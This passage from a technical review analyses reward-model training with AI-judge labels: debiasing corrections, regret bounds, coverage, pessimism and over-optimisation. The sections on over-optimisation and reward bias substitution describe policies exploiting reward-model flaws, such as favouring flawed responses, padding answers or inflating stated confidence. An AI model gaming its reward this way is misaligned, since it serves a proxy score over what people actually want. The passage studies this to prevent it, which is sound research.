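When N is very large, the last term disappears. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives $b = 1 - a + aC/\sigma_f^2$, and substituting this back leaves

$$V(a) = (1-a)^2B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

S is the part of the human gradient's variance that the teacher's gradient on the same pair cannot predict. The best weight and the error it achieves are

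$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}, \qquad V^* = a^*\,\frac{S}{n}$$

This is the earlier formula for the best weight on a biased estimate, with S/n in place of the human estimate's full variance. An unbiased gradient in this family must have a = 1, so its error is at least S/n for every b. When S is above zero and B is finite, $a^*$ is below 1, so the best ABC-Align gradient has an error below S/n.

The table compares the options for the example, where S is 0.64 and S/n is 0.0128.

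| Gradient | Error when B² = 0.002 | Error when B² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Full correction, λ = 1 (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| Best unbiased correction, λ = 0.6 (a = 1, b = 0.6) | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Teacher labels only (a = 0, b = 1) | 0.0020 | 0.0500 |
| Best mix without teacher labels on the human pairs | 0.0018 | 0.0143 |
| Best a and b | 0.0017 | 0.0102 |

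With the accurate teacher, the best human weight is 0.14. The error is a seventh of the unbiased floor, but discarding the human labels would preserve nearly all of that improvement. With the more biased teacher, the best human weight is 0.80, and ABC-Align's error is a fifth below the floor. Having the teacher label the human pairs matters more with this teacher, lowering the error from 0.0143 to 0.0102.

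### From the derivation to a training run

These figures assume that the team knows B, S and the other quantities. Frankel and colleagues estimate B² by splitting each human-labelled batch into two halves. In each half they subtract the teacher-labelled gradient from the human-labelled one, then take the inner product of the two differences. The sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average and leave B². The estimate is noisy. If the variance in the example were spread evenly over 20 parameters, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 0.008, four times the B² of the accurate teacher. When the estimate is negative, they replace it with zero, and the formula then gives the human labels no weight for that step.

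For reward models they use a second method, which extends the PP-SSL rule of shortening the gradient. That rule fails once a can vary, because a teacher's bias may point against the true gradient, and trusting the teacher then shortens the update without making it more accurate. They therefore estimate this effect from the half-batches and subtract it. They prove that the average error over T steps then exceeds that of the best fixed a and b by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. ABC-Align did better in their experiments than every method they compared it with, but they also smoothed the estimate over successive steps, which weakens the guarantee.

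A larger gap between theory and practice is that the proofs assume each step draws human-labelled pairs independently of earlier steps, whereas a real project reuses one small set. Frankel and colleagues' synthetic experiment reuses 50 human-labelled pairs over 2,000 steps.

With fresh pairs, the sampling errors at different steps are independent, and small steps average them out. In one version of their convergence bound, the step size multiplies the variance but not the squared bias, so a developer with unlimited fresh human labels and time to take small steps would set a to 1. With a fixed set, the same sampling error recurs at every step, and no step size removes it. Their convergence bound has no term for this error, but V(a,b) still gives its size for parameters chosen without looking at the set, provided n is the size of the whole set.

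The distinction changes the best weight. Suppose a team has 1,000 human-labelled pairs and draws 32 of them at each step, with the same variances as before and B² = 0.002. A controller that minimises the error of each step uses n = 32 and gives the human labels a weight of 0.09. Over a long run, the noise from drawing batches averages out and only the sampling error of the 1,000 pairs remains, so the formula should use n = 1,000, which gives a weight of 0.76. Such a controller could therefore give the teacher's labels far too much weight.

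Reuse also causes trouble for any correction that subtracts a loss. Take a human-labelled pair on which the person chose the first response and the teacher chose the second, and let m be the fitted gap in favour of the first. With λ = 1, the pair contributes the human loss minus the teacher loss,

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) - \log(1+e^{m}) = -m$$

This has no minimum. A flexible model can lower its training loss indefinitely by memorising the pair and raising m, unless doing so also raises the loss on the machine-labelled pairs. A smaller positive λ only slows the decrease. Unbiasedness does not prevent this, because the loss is unbiased for a fixed model but not for one fitted to the same pairs. Developers would need early stopping, a penalty on large gaps or a model with few adjustable parameters.

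Teams care about the error in reward gaps, which even a perfect estimate of the gradient error would not measure. A gradient error $e$ shifts the final parameters by roughly $A^{-1}e$, where $A$ is the curvature of the loss. Near a gap of zero, the resulting mean squared error in reward gaps is about $4e^{\top}A^{-1}e$. A squared gradient error of 0.01 produces a squared gap error of 0.16 in a direction where the curvature is 0.25, and 1.6 where it is 0.025. Curvature is low for features that seldom differ much between the two responses in a pair. ABC-Align uses a single value of $a$ for all parameters and chooses it by the total gradient error, so a small bias in a low-curvature direction hardly affects the choice but can still distort the reward.

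### Debiased losses for training a policy

The unbiasedness argument holds only if the human-labelled and machine-labelled pairs come from the same source. Often they do not, for example when a team reuses an old human-labelled dataset and has an AI judge label responses from its current model. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) extend the correction to this case in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* and train the policy without a separate reward model.

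Their first method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO rearranges the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to express the reward as $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It then substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, so the preference pairs train the policy directly.

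Debiased DPO (DDPO) starts from the DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of its error. Let $\ell_i(z)$ be the DPO loss on pair i with label z, $\hat z_i$ the judge's label and $z_i$ the human one:

$$L_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

The first sum runs over the AI-labelled pairs and the second over the human-labelled ones. If every $w_i$ is 1, this is the prediction-powered loss with λ = 1, and it has the same weakness when a flexible model memorises disagreements. The density-ratio weight $w_i$ adjusts for the fact that different models wrote the responses in the two sets. For each of the two responses in a pair, Xia and colleagues divide its probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled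 ones, and $w_i$ is the product of the two ratios. If both responses are twice as likely under the first model, the pair has a weight of 4. The weights do not adjust for a difference in prompts.

Such weights can become extreme for long text, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments). If one model assigns each token a probability 5% higher than the other, the ratio of their probabilities for a 100-token response is about 131, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 17,000. With weights that large, a few pairs would determine the whole correction.

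Xia and colleagues bound how far the expected reward of the DDPO policy can fall below the best achievable. The bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{h}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{h\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

where h measures the flexibility of the policy class, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and $\lVert\hat w - w\rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights. The last term vanishes when both models are known. In the second term, a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs makes n human labels count like 10n. A more realistic rate is higher. Two labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project disagreed on 28% of comparisons, and a judge as good as another labeller would make n labels count like about 3.6n.

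The bound is hard to use numerically because its constant ε is a lower limit on the probabilities that the reference policy gives to responses, as well as on the weights. A response of 100 tokens with an average probability of one half per token has a probability below $10^{-30}$, so 1/ε exceeds $10^{30}$. The bound shows how the loss of reward shrinks as datasets grow, but it can't be used to estimate how large a dataset needs to be.

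The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), drops the Bradley-Terry model. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the reference policy, minus a KL penalty. At each step the current policy generates new responses, and the judge compares them with responses from the reference policy. The judge's average preference probability estimates the policy's win rate. DIPO then subtracts an estimate of the judge's error in that win rate, computed from the differences between AI and human labels on the human-labelled pairs.

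The weights in this correction depend on the current policy because they make the human-labelled pairs represent pairs the policy would generate. As the policy changes, fewer of the old pairs resemble its responses, and the weights vary more. DIPO clips the weights to a fixed range for stability. Clipping would reintroduce some bias, but the theory assumes that every weight lies within the range.

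The bound on DIPO's shortfall in win rate is proportional to

$$\beta + \sqrt{h\Big(\tfrac1n+\tfrac1N\Big)} + h\Big(\tfrac1n+\tfrac1N\Big) + \lVert\text{error in density ratio}\rVert\cdot\lVert\text{error in judge}\rVert$$

The last term is a product, so it is zero if either the density ratio or the judge is exactly right, and small if both are nearly right. The human sample size n enters through the 1/n term, which a better judge does not shrink, unlike the corresponding term in the DDPO bound.

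Xia and colleagues also prove that, as both datasets grow with N larger than n, DIPO's estimate of the win rate has a lower mean squared error than an estimate from human labels alone. When N is much larger than n, it reaches the lowest variance available to any regular estimator, a class that excludes estimators which shrink towards the teacher when its bias looks small. But the proof assumes that the judge's error goes to zero as the data grow, which is not true of an AI judge that consistently favours long answers. With correct weights, DIPO would remain unbiased for such a judge, but it could be noisier than an estimate from human labels alone because it always applies the full correction.

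A variant called DIPO+ adds an estimate from the human labels to the DIPO estimate. The expected value of this sum is about twice the win rate. Unless β is doubled too, the KL penalty is effectively half as strong, and any comparison between DIPO+ and DIPO mixes the effect of the human labels with the effect of a weaker penalty. Xia and colleagues found that their debiased methods beat training on the mixed labels in most of their tests, which often used a language model in place of human labellers.

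### When the reward model is too simple

The same correction can help without an AI judge. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case in which the reward model cannot represent people's preferences. The model may have too few parameters, or people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. The paper's method is variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO).

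VRPO first fits an auxiliary preference model to act as the teacher. This model is more flexible than the reward model and need not give each response a score. The reference policy generates new pairs of responses to the prompts in the human dataset, and the auxiliary model estimates the probability that people would prefer each response to the other. VRPO's loss starts with the loss on the human labels, adds the expected loss on the new pairs, and subtracts the expected loss on the human-labelled pairs, with both expectations taken under the auxiliary model's probabilities. This has the same form as the prediction-powered loss with λ = 1. Developers usually know the reference policy exactly, so they can generate as many pairs from the right distribution as they like.

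An invented example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose a reward model has only one adjustable weight, for being the longer response. People choose the longer response 90% of the time when it adds facts and 50% of the time when it repeats itself, and the reference policy writes both kinds of pair equally often. This reward model's best prediction is 70% for every pair. A human sample with too many fact-adding pairs would push the prediction above 70%. The auxiliary model can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and the generated pairs show their true proportions, so the correction removes the effect of the unbalanced sample. This removes 0.04 of the gradient's variance of 0.21 per pair, or 19%. The remaining 0.17 comes from people disagreeing about the same pair.

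Ye and colleagues approximate the average over new responses by sampling a pair for each prompt. If a team generated only one pair per human-labelled pair and kept reusing it, the noise from the generated pairs would add back 0.04 and cancel the gain. Sampling new pairs on each pass through the data avoids this.

Their variance theorem has the same structure as the example. The reduction in the variance of the fitted parameters equals a non-negative term of order 1/n, plus a remainder of order $n^{-3/2}$ and a second remainder proportional to 1/n times the auxiliary model's largest squared error. The second remainder is negligible only if the auxiliary model approaches people's true preferences on every pair, which a flexible model trained on few human labels may not do. If the auxiliary model is trained on the same comparisons it later corrects, its errors on them will also look too small.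 The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which trains the auxiliary model on one part of the data and uses it on another.

A second theorem extends the gain to the policy. The policy's expected shortfall in reward is the sum of a fixed part, a part proportional to the parameters' variance and a smaller remainder. The fixed part comes from the reward model's simplicity, and VRPO does not change it. In the example, a policy trained with VRPO would still earn reward for padding its answers. Ye and colleagues report that VRPO's responses won most comparisons against those of nine other methods.

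VRPO is also doubly robust. If the reward model can represent people's preferences, training targets the right parameters as long as at least one of the reference policy and the auxiliary model is correct.

The variance reduction disappears when the reward model is correct. At the true parameters, the gradient from human labels on each pair averages to zero across labellers. The gradient from any one label then reflects only disagreement between labellers, which the auxiliary model cannot predict.

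The argument also applies to an AI judge, which sees the two responses but not the person who will compare them. For a correct reward model near its solution, C is therefore zero, S equals $\sigma^2$, and the best unbiased method makes no correction. The value of 0.6 in the worked example is more plausible at the start of training, when the model still scores all responses equally. At that point, a teacher that agrees with people on 80% of pairs has a gradient correlation of roughly 0.6 with them. The correlation falls as the model improves, and unless the model is too simple, an unbiased method loses its advantage over labelled-only training, although ABC-Align can still gain by accepting bias.

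### How many human labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered methods are more likely to help in evaluation, where the aim is to estimate a single average, such as a model's accuracy. Even there, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many machine labels are available. Frankel and colleagues cite the proof of this limit, which is in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025).

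For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The most informative judge with that accuracy flags 20% of the answers, made up of every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44. An unbiased correction multiplies the variance by one minus that figure, so each human label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the judge. If the model made fewer errors, that number would get closer to 2 but never exceed it.

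Disagreement between people also limits how much a judge can add to human preference labels. Suppose people prefer one model to another in about half of comparisons. If a judge agrees with a labeller 72% of the time, as labellers in the summarisation project agreed with each other, the squared correlation between their choices is 0.19, and 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's give as precise an estimate as about 1,240 human labels alone. Even a judge that reported the exact share of people who would choose each response would raise that only to about 1,790, because the rest of the variance comes from individual tastes.

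With a small sample, the correction can make an estimate worse. According to Frankel and colleagues, Mani and colleagues (2025) show that a version with tuned λ can have a larger error than human labels alone, unless the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on n. The tuning uses the same few labels as the estimate, so it adds noise.

The Dorner result applies to unbiased corrections. Frankel and colleagues present ABC-Align as a way to avoid its limits, and the formula for $V^*$ supports this claim when B is small. But a team must then use the same limited set of human labels to establish that B is small.

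### Choosing which pairs people label

In the methods described so far, people label a random sample of pairs. Frankel and colleagues list several extensions of prediction-powered inference that choose the sample instead, including work by Zrnic and Candès (2024), Kluger and Bates (2026) and Sfyraki and Wang (2026). Choosing the sample can make better use of human labels, because labels on pairs that the teacher gets right contribute little. With λ = 1 and many machine labels, the correction's noise comes almost entirely from estimating the average difference between the human and teacher gradients, and the difference is zero for any pair where the two labels agree.

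Suppose a team selects each pair with a probability of its choosing and divides the pair's contribution by that probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The variance is lowest when the probability is proportional to

$$\lVert J(x)\rVert\,\sqrt{P(\text{human and teacher disagree}\mid x)}$$

where J(x) is the slope of the pair's reward gap with respect to the parameters. People should label pairs on which the teacher is likely to be wrong and to which the reward model is sensitive.

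A judge that favours long answers might disagree with people on 4% of ordinary pairs, which make up 90% of the data, and on 64% of pairs in which the shorter answer looks better. If all pairs have the same slope, the team should spend 31% of its human labels on the latter instead of 10%. This reduces the mean square of the correction's terms from 0.100 to 0.068, which is equivalent to having about 50% more human labels.

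The disagreement rates are not known in advance. Estimating them from a random pilot sample is safer than relying on the judge's own uncertainty, because a biased judge can assign high confidence to the pairs it gets wrong. A team that sent people only the uncertain pairs would never find those errors. Every pair also needs some chance of selection, since reweighting cannot correct for a kind of pair that people never see.

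Some pipelines send difficult pairs to people and accept the judge's labels on the rest. Frankel and colleagues distinguish these pipelines from methods that correct bias, because the accepted labels keep whatever bias they had. Xia and colleagues leave adaptive data collection to future work. Their proofs assume that human comparisons are collected independently, which is no longer true once earlier labels influence which pairs people see next.

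## From reward error to policy quality

A reward model with a smaller average error can produce a worse policy, because the policy may come to write responses unlike the ones developers used to measure that error.

Let J(π) be the KL-penalised objective with the true reward $r^*$ in place of the learned one. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises it, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the version with the learned reward $\hat r$. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is the amount by which it falls short, $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, split it as follows:

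$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\Big]$$

The first term is the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy's responses, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the learned policy's responses. The third lowers the regret, and is larger when the two policies differ more. The training pairs do not appear in the formula. The second term is usually the main problem, because training pushes $\hat\pi$ towards responses that $\hat r$ scores highly, including those it overrates.

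### When errors are small

Write e for the error $\hat r - r^*$. Each policy is the reference policy reweighted by its own exponentiated reward, so $\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y\mid x)\,e^{e(x,y)/\beta}$. In other words, the learned policy is the best policy with extra weight on overrated responses. The regret also equals β times $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts, which gives

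$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{e/\beta}\big]\Big]$$

If e is small compared with β, the first part is about $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e] + \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(e)/\beta$ and the second about $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e] + \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(e)/2\beta$. Subtracting leaves

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\,e(x,y)\big]$$

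The result is exact when the errors on the best policy's responses follow a normal distribution.

As before, an error that is the same for every response to a prompt adds no regret. The variance is half the mean squared error in the reward gap between two independent responses from $\pi^*$. With β = 0.1, a mean squared gap error of 0.04 on such pairs gives a regret of about 0.1.

With e split into its bias b and a part $\varepsilon_S$ that varies with the training sample S, the expected regret is about

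$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(b) + \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\varepsilon_S)\Big]$$

Squared bias and variance therefore count equally. If the subscript H marks labelled-only training and M marks training on the enlarged dataset, enlarging the dataset helps when

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(b_M) - \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(b_H)\big] < \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\varepsilon_H) - \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\varepsilon_M)\big]$$

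This is the same trade-off as before, but measured on different responses. Suppose an AI judge overrates by 1 any answer that ends with a list of sources. If 1% of the responses in the training pairs have such a list, the variance of the bias across those responses is about 0.01. If 20% of the best policy's responses have one, the variance across that policy's responses, which are the ones that matter here, is 0.16. Nobody can sample from the best policy, so in practice a team would have to check the bias on responses from its current policy.

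The formula also suggests how quickly more labels reduce regret. The variance of a fitted reward falls roughly as 1/n, so its contribution to regret does too. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a matching result. With a KL penalty and good data, the number of comparisons needed to reach a small regret R is proportional to 1/(βR), whereas earlier analyses gave 1/R². Their theorems assume correct labels. With a biased teacher, the regret levels off near $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(b)/2\beta$, however many pairs the teacher labels.

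### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Best-of-k has no β, but it shows the same trade-off. Suppose a policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, and the learned score of each response is its true quality plus a bias and an estimation error. These three terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations 1, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winning score averages $1.77\sqrt{1+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$. Only a share $1/(1+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$ of a high score reflects quality, on average, which gives

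$$\text{true gain} = \frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

| Reward model | Estimation error | Bias | Learned score of the winner | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.0 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Enlarged with a mildly biased teacher | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.09 | 1.49 |
| Enlarged with a more biased teacher | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.78 | 1.12 |

A perfect reward model would gain 1.77. The mildly biased teacher recovers almost half of the gain that the human-only model loses, and the more biased teacher makes the choice of response worse. The break-even bias is 0.98. The third reward model picks the worst responses but gives them the highest scores, so a team cannot compare reward models by the scores they give to their chosen responses.

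### Noise that averages out

Some reward errors disappear during policy training without any better data. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyse REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. It estimates the gradient by averaging over K rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task. If each reward carries independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², the average gradient stays correct, and the noise adds at most an amount proportional to σ²/K to its variance. A systematic bias behaves differently. Let B be the total bias that the policy expects to collect over a rollout, and $\nabla B$ its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The mean squared error of the estimated gradient is then

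$$\frac{\text{variance from one rollout}}{K} + \lVert\nabla B\rVert^2$$

More rollouts shrink only the first term.

A team with a fixed budget can buy a few accurate rewards or many noisy ones. The noise is lowest with the source that has the smallest product of cost per reward and noise variance. If a human rating costs a dollar and a judge's rating costs a cent, an unbiased judge is the better purchase as long as its noise variance is less than 100 times the human's.

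The averaging result applies to noise that is drawn again each time a response is scored. A fitted reward model always gives the same response the same score, so during policy training its estimation error acts like a bias, and extra rollouts do not remove it. Pseudo-labels can therefore reduce an error that longer policy training would leave in place.

### Coverage and pessimism

People label training pairs, but regret depends on the policy's responses. How far a small error on the first guarantees a small error on the second is called coverage. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure it with a coefficient. For a reward function r, let $\delta_r$ be its error in the gap between two responses. Their coefficient is

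$$C = \max_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target policy vs reference}}[\delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}[\delta_r^2]}}$$

where the maximum runs over every reward function that the model could represent, and C is set to zero if the ratio is never positive.

In the list-of-sources example, suppose the only unknown is how much people value the list. If 1% of training responses have a list, about 2% of training pairs contain exactly one response with a list. An error of w in the list's value then produces a root-mean-square gap error of 0.14w across all training pairs. If 20% of the target policy's responses have a list, against 1% of the reference policy's, the average gap error is 0.19w and C is about 1.35. If only one training response in 10,000 had a list, C would be about 14. The team would then need roughly 110 times as many labels, because the number needed grows with C².

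Zhan and colleagues' method is an example of pessimism. It keeps every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best fit does, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward, measured relative to the reference. The resulting shortfall against a target policy is at most proportional to

$$C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{complexity of the reward class})}{n}}$$

Here κ is the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope, and κ is about 22 if reward gaps can reach 3. The data need to cover only the target policy, but Zhan and colleagues prove that every method needs this coverage. Covering each step separately is not enough, because people judge whole responses.

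Xiong and colleagues describe a simpler form of pessimism, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each reward. If the penalty is always at least as large as the error, $\hat r$ never exceeds $r^*$, and the second term of the regret decomposition cannot be positive. However, the policy misses good responses that are unlike the training data.

Pooling pseudo-labels with human labels undermines this protection. Both methods calculate uncertainty by assuming that labels follow people's true preferences. Adding 19,000 machine-labelled pairs to 1,000 similar human-labelled ones divides the estimated uncertainty by about 4.5 but leaves the teacher's bias in place. The true reward may then lie outside the set of reward functions the method keeps. Disagreement within an ensemble (several reward models trained separately) has the same weakness, because models trained on the same pseudo-labels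 learn the same mistakes. Computing the penalty from the human labels alone would be safer.

Machine labels are more useful for covering responses that people have not compared. A machine judge can compare thousands of pairs in which one response has a list of sources, but any bias it has for or against such lists then enters the reward. Fresh pairs clearly help when the labels are correct. Zhao and colleagues collect comparisons in two stages, first on the reference policy's responses and then on those of a policy trained on the first batch. With this method, poor coverage raises the minimum number of comparisons instead of multiplying the number needed at every level of accuracy.

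### What LEASE proves

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds for both the reward model and the policy when a reward model labels its own data. The method is for control tasks with many recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions) but few human comparisons. It learns to simulate the environment, generates new trajectories, and has an ensemble of reward models label pairs of them. It keeps the pairs on which the ensemble is confident and its members agree, then retrains the ensemble on those and the human-labelled pairs.

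In the notation used here, their reward bound holds with probability at least 1−δ:

$$L(\phi) \le \hat L(\phi) + \eta\,\Omega + 4\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(n+N)}}$$

$L$ is the expected loss on correctly labelled pairs and $\hat L$ the training loss. The pseudo-label error rate is at most $\eta$, and $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how easily the model class can fit random labels.

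More pseudo-labels shrink the last term and normally $\mathfrak{R}$ as well, but not ηΩ, which depends on how often the teacher is wrong. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 lowers the last term from 0.41 to 0.04 at δ = 0.05. In three of the simulated tasks, about 13% of the pseudo-labels are wrong after filtering. At that rate, if no loss exceeds 3, ηΩ adds 0.39 and cancels the reduction. The bound would then improve only through a smaller $\mathfrak{R}$ or a lower training loss.

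Filtering lowers η, but it conflicts with the proof's assumption that all n+N pairs are random draws from one source. The filter keeps pairs on which the reward models were already confident, so a low loss on the filtered data does not guarantee a low loss on harder pairs. The bound is also loose, because $\hat L$ adds the average loss on human labels to the average loss on pseudo-labels and so counts the loss roughly twice.

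The policy bound compares the learned policy with μ, the policy that recorded the data. Here J is the expected discounted reward without a KL penalty:

$$J(\mu) - J(\hat\pi) \le \xi + \frac{1+C(\hat\pi)}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{nL^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{4R_{\max}^2\log(1/\delta)}{nL}}\right)$$

The term ξ comes from the policy-learning algorithm and would remain even with perfect rewards. L is now the length of a trajectory, γ the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\mathcal{N}$ the complexity of the reward class and c a constant. The coverage coefficient C($\hat\pi$) is the size of the average reward error under the learned policy divided by its size under μ.

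Neither η nor N appears in this bound. The proof covers a reward model trained on human comparisons alone, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generated pairs could make the reward error smaller or larger. Replacing n with n+N would shrink the bound as pseudo-labels are added, but it would wrongly treat them all as correct. So the two bounds together do not prove that pseudo-labels improve the policy, although LEASE raised average scores in simulated control tasks.

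The coefficient also averages signed errors, so errors of opposite sign cancel. If half the recorded actions have an error of +1 and half have −1, the denominator is zero and the bound is infinite. Pseudo-labels could also raise C($\hat\pi$) by reducing the average error on recorded data more than on the learned policy's actions. To settle the question, a bound would need a term for the teacher's bias on the actions the new policy takes.

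### Over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimisation by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. Xiong and colleagues adapt a pattern from that work in which the learned and gold rewards rise together at first, while the policy's responses still resemble the training data. As the policy moves further from that data, the learned reward keeps rising but the gold reward falls.

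A single rare flaw can produce this pattern. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the reference policy's responses, and the reward model measures it perfectly. One response in a thousand also has a flaw that lowers the true reward by 1, but the teacher labels the flaw as a merit, so the reward model adds 1 instead. Lowering β makes the policy optimise the reward model's score more strongly.

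| β | Share of the policy's responses with the flaw | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.86 | −0.06 |

A labelled-only reward model without the flaw, but with a normally distributed estimation error of standard deviation 0.3, has a mean squared error of 0.09 on the reference policy's responses. This is more than 20 times the flawed model's 0.004. Yet at β = 0.1, the policy trained with the labelled-only model has a true reward of 0.90 and a regret of 0.45, compared with a regret of 1.60 for the flawed model. The small-error formula correctly predicts the regret of 0.45, but it predicts almost no regret for the flawed model because the best policy hardly ever writes a flawed response. The approximation fails for the flawed model because an error of 2 is far too large when β is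 0.1.

The opposite mistake does almost no harm. If the reward model took 2 points off one harmless response in a thousand, the policy would avoid those responses and lose about 0.0001. Pessimistic methods rely on this asymmetry.

The amount of optimisation can also change which reward model is better. With best-of-16 sampling, the flaw would come up on only 1.6% of prompts, so the flawed model would be an excellent choice. That share would rise to 63% with best-of-1,000.

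### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the better response higher. In the best-of-16 example, the three reward models would have accuracies of 75%, 82% and 72%, which put them in the same order as their true gains. But the example assumes that a reward model's errors on the test pairs are typical of its errors on the policy's responses.

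In the example with the rare flaw, accuracy does not predict which reward model trains the better policy. At most 0.2% of test pairs from the reference policy would contain a flawed response, so the flawed model is at least 99.8% accurate. The labelled-only model is 75% accurate but trains the better policy at β = 0.1.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by c. If true rewards are normally distributed, the policy achieves a share 1 − (1−c)² of the best possible improvement in the penalised objective. Shrinking every gap to 0.57 of its true size preserves 82% of that improvement. Doubling every gap preserves none, even though every pair is still ranked correctly, because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy cancels the higher reward. A team can correct for scale by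 retuning β, so scale errors matter most when a team reuses a β it chose for another reward model. They make no difference to best-of-k.

Some evidence from language models supports this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, trained the weakest policy. It also cites Malik and colleagues (2026), who found that high test scores can fail to carry over to the policy when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that even a provable limit on the expected reward error does not, in general, guarantee low regret.

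Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result about removing a bias from a reward model. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test data, but different reference policies. Any score computed on the test data is therefore the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward. But the correction works without side effects in the first case, helps overall but increases another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another for no benefit in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth.

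### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose a team finds that its AI judge favours long answers, and the team corrects the reward for length. If the judge also favours a confident tone, the correction can make the policy worse.

In this example, length and confidence are measured in standard deviations, and neither affects true quality. Longer answers tend to hedge more, so we assume a correlation of −0.6 between the two. The reward model adds 0.5 per standard deviation of each. With normally distributed features and β = 1, training raises average confidence by 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the team removes the reward for length, training raises it by 0.5 instead. The two biases had partly cancelled, so removing one increases the variance of the bias from 0.20 to 0.25 and the regret by a quarter.

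Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and report an example from a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty from its reward for each token. They compared two penalty strengths with no penalty, using four random seeds for each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
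| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
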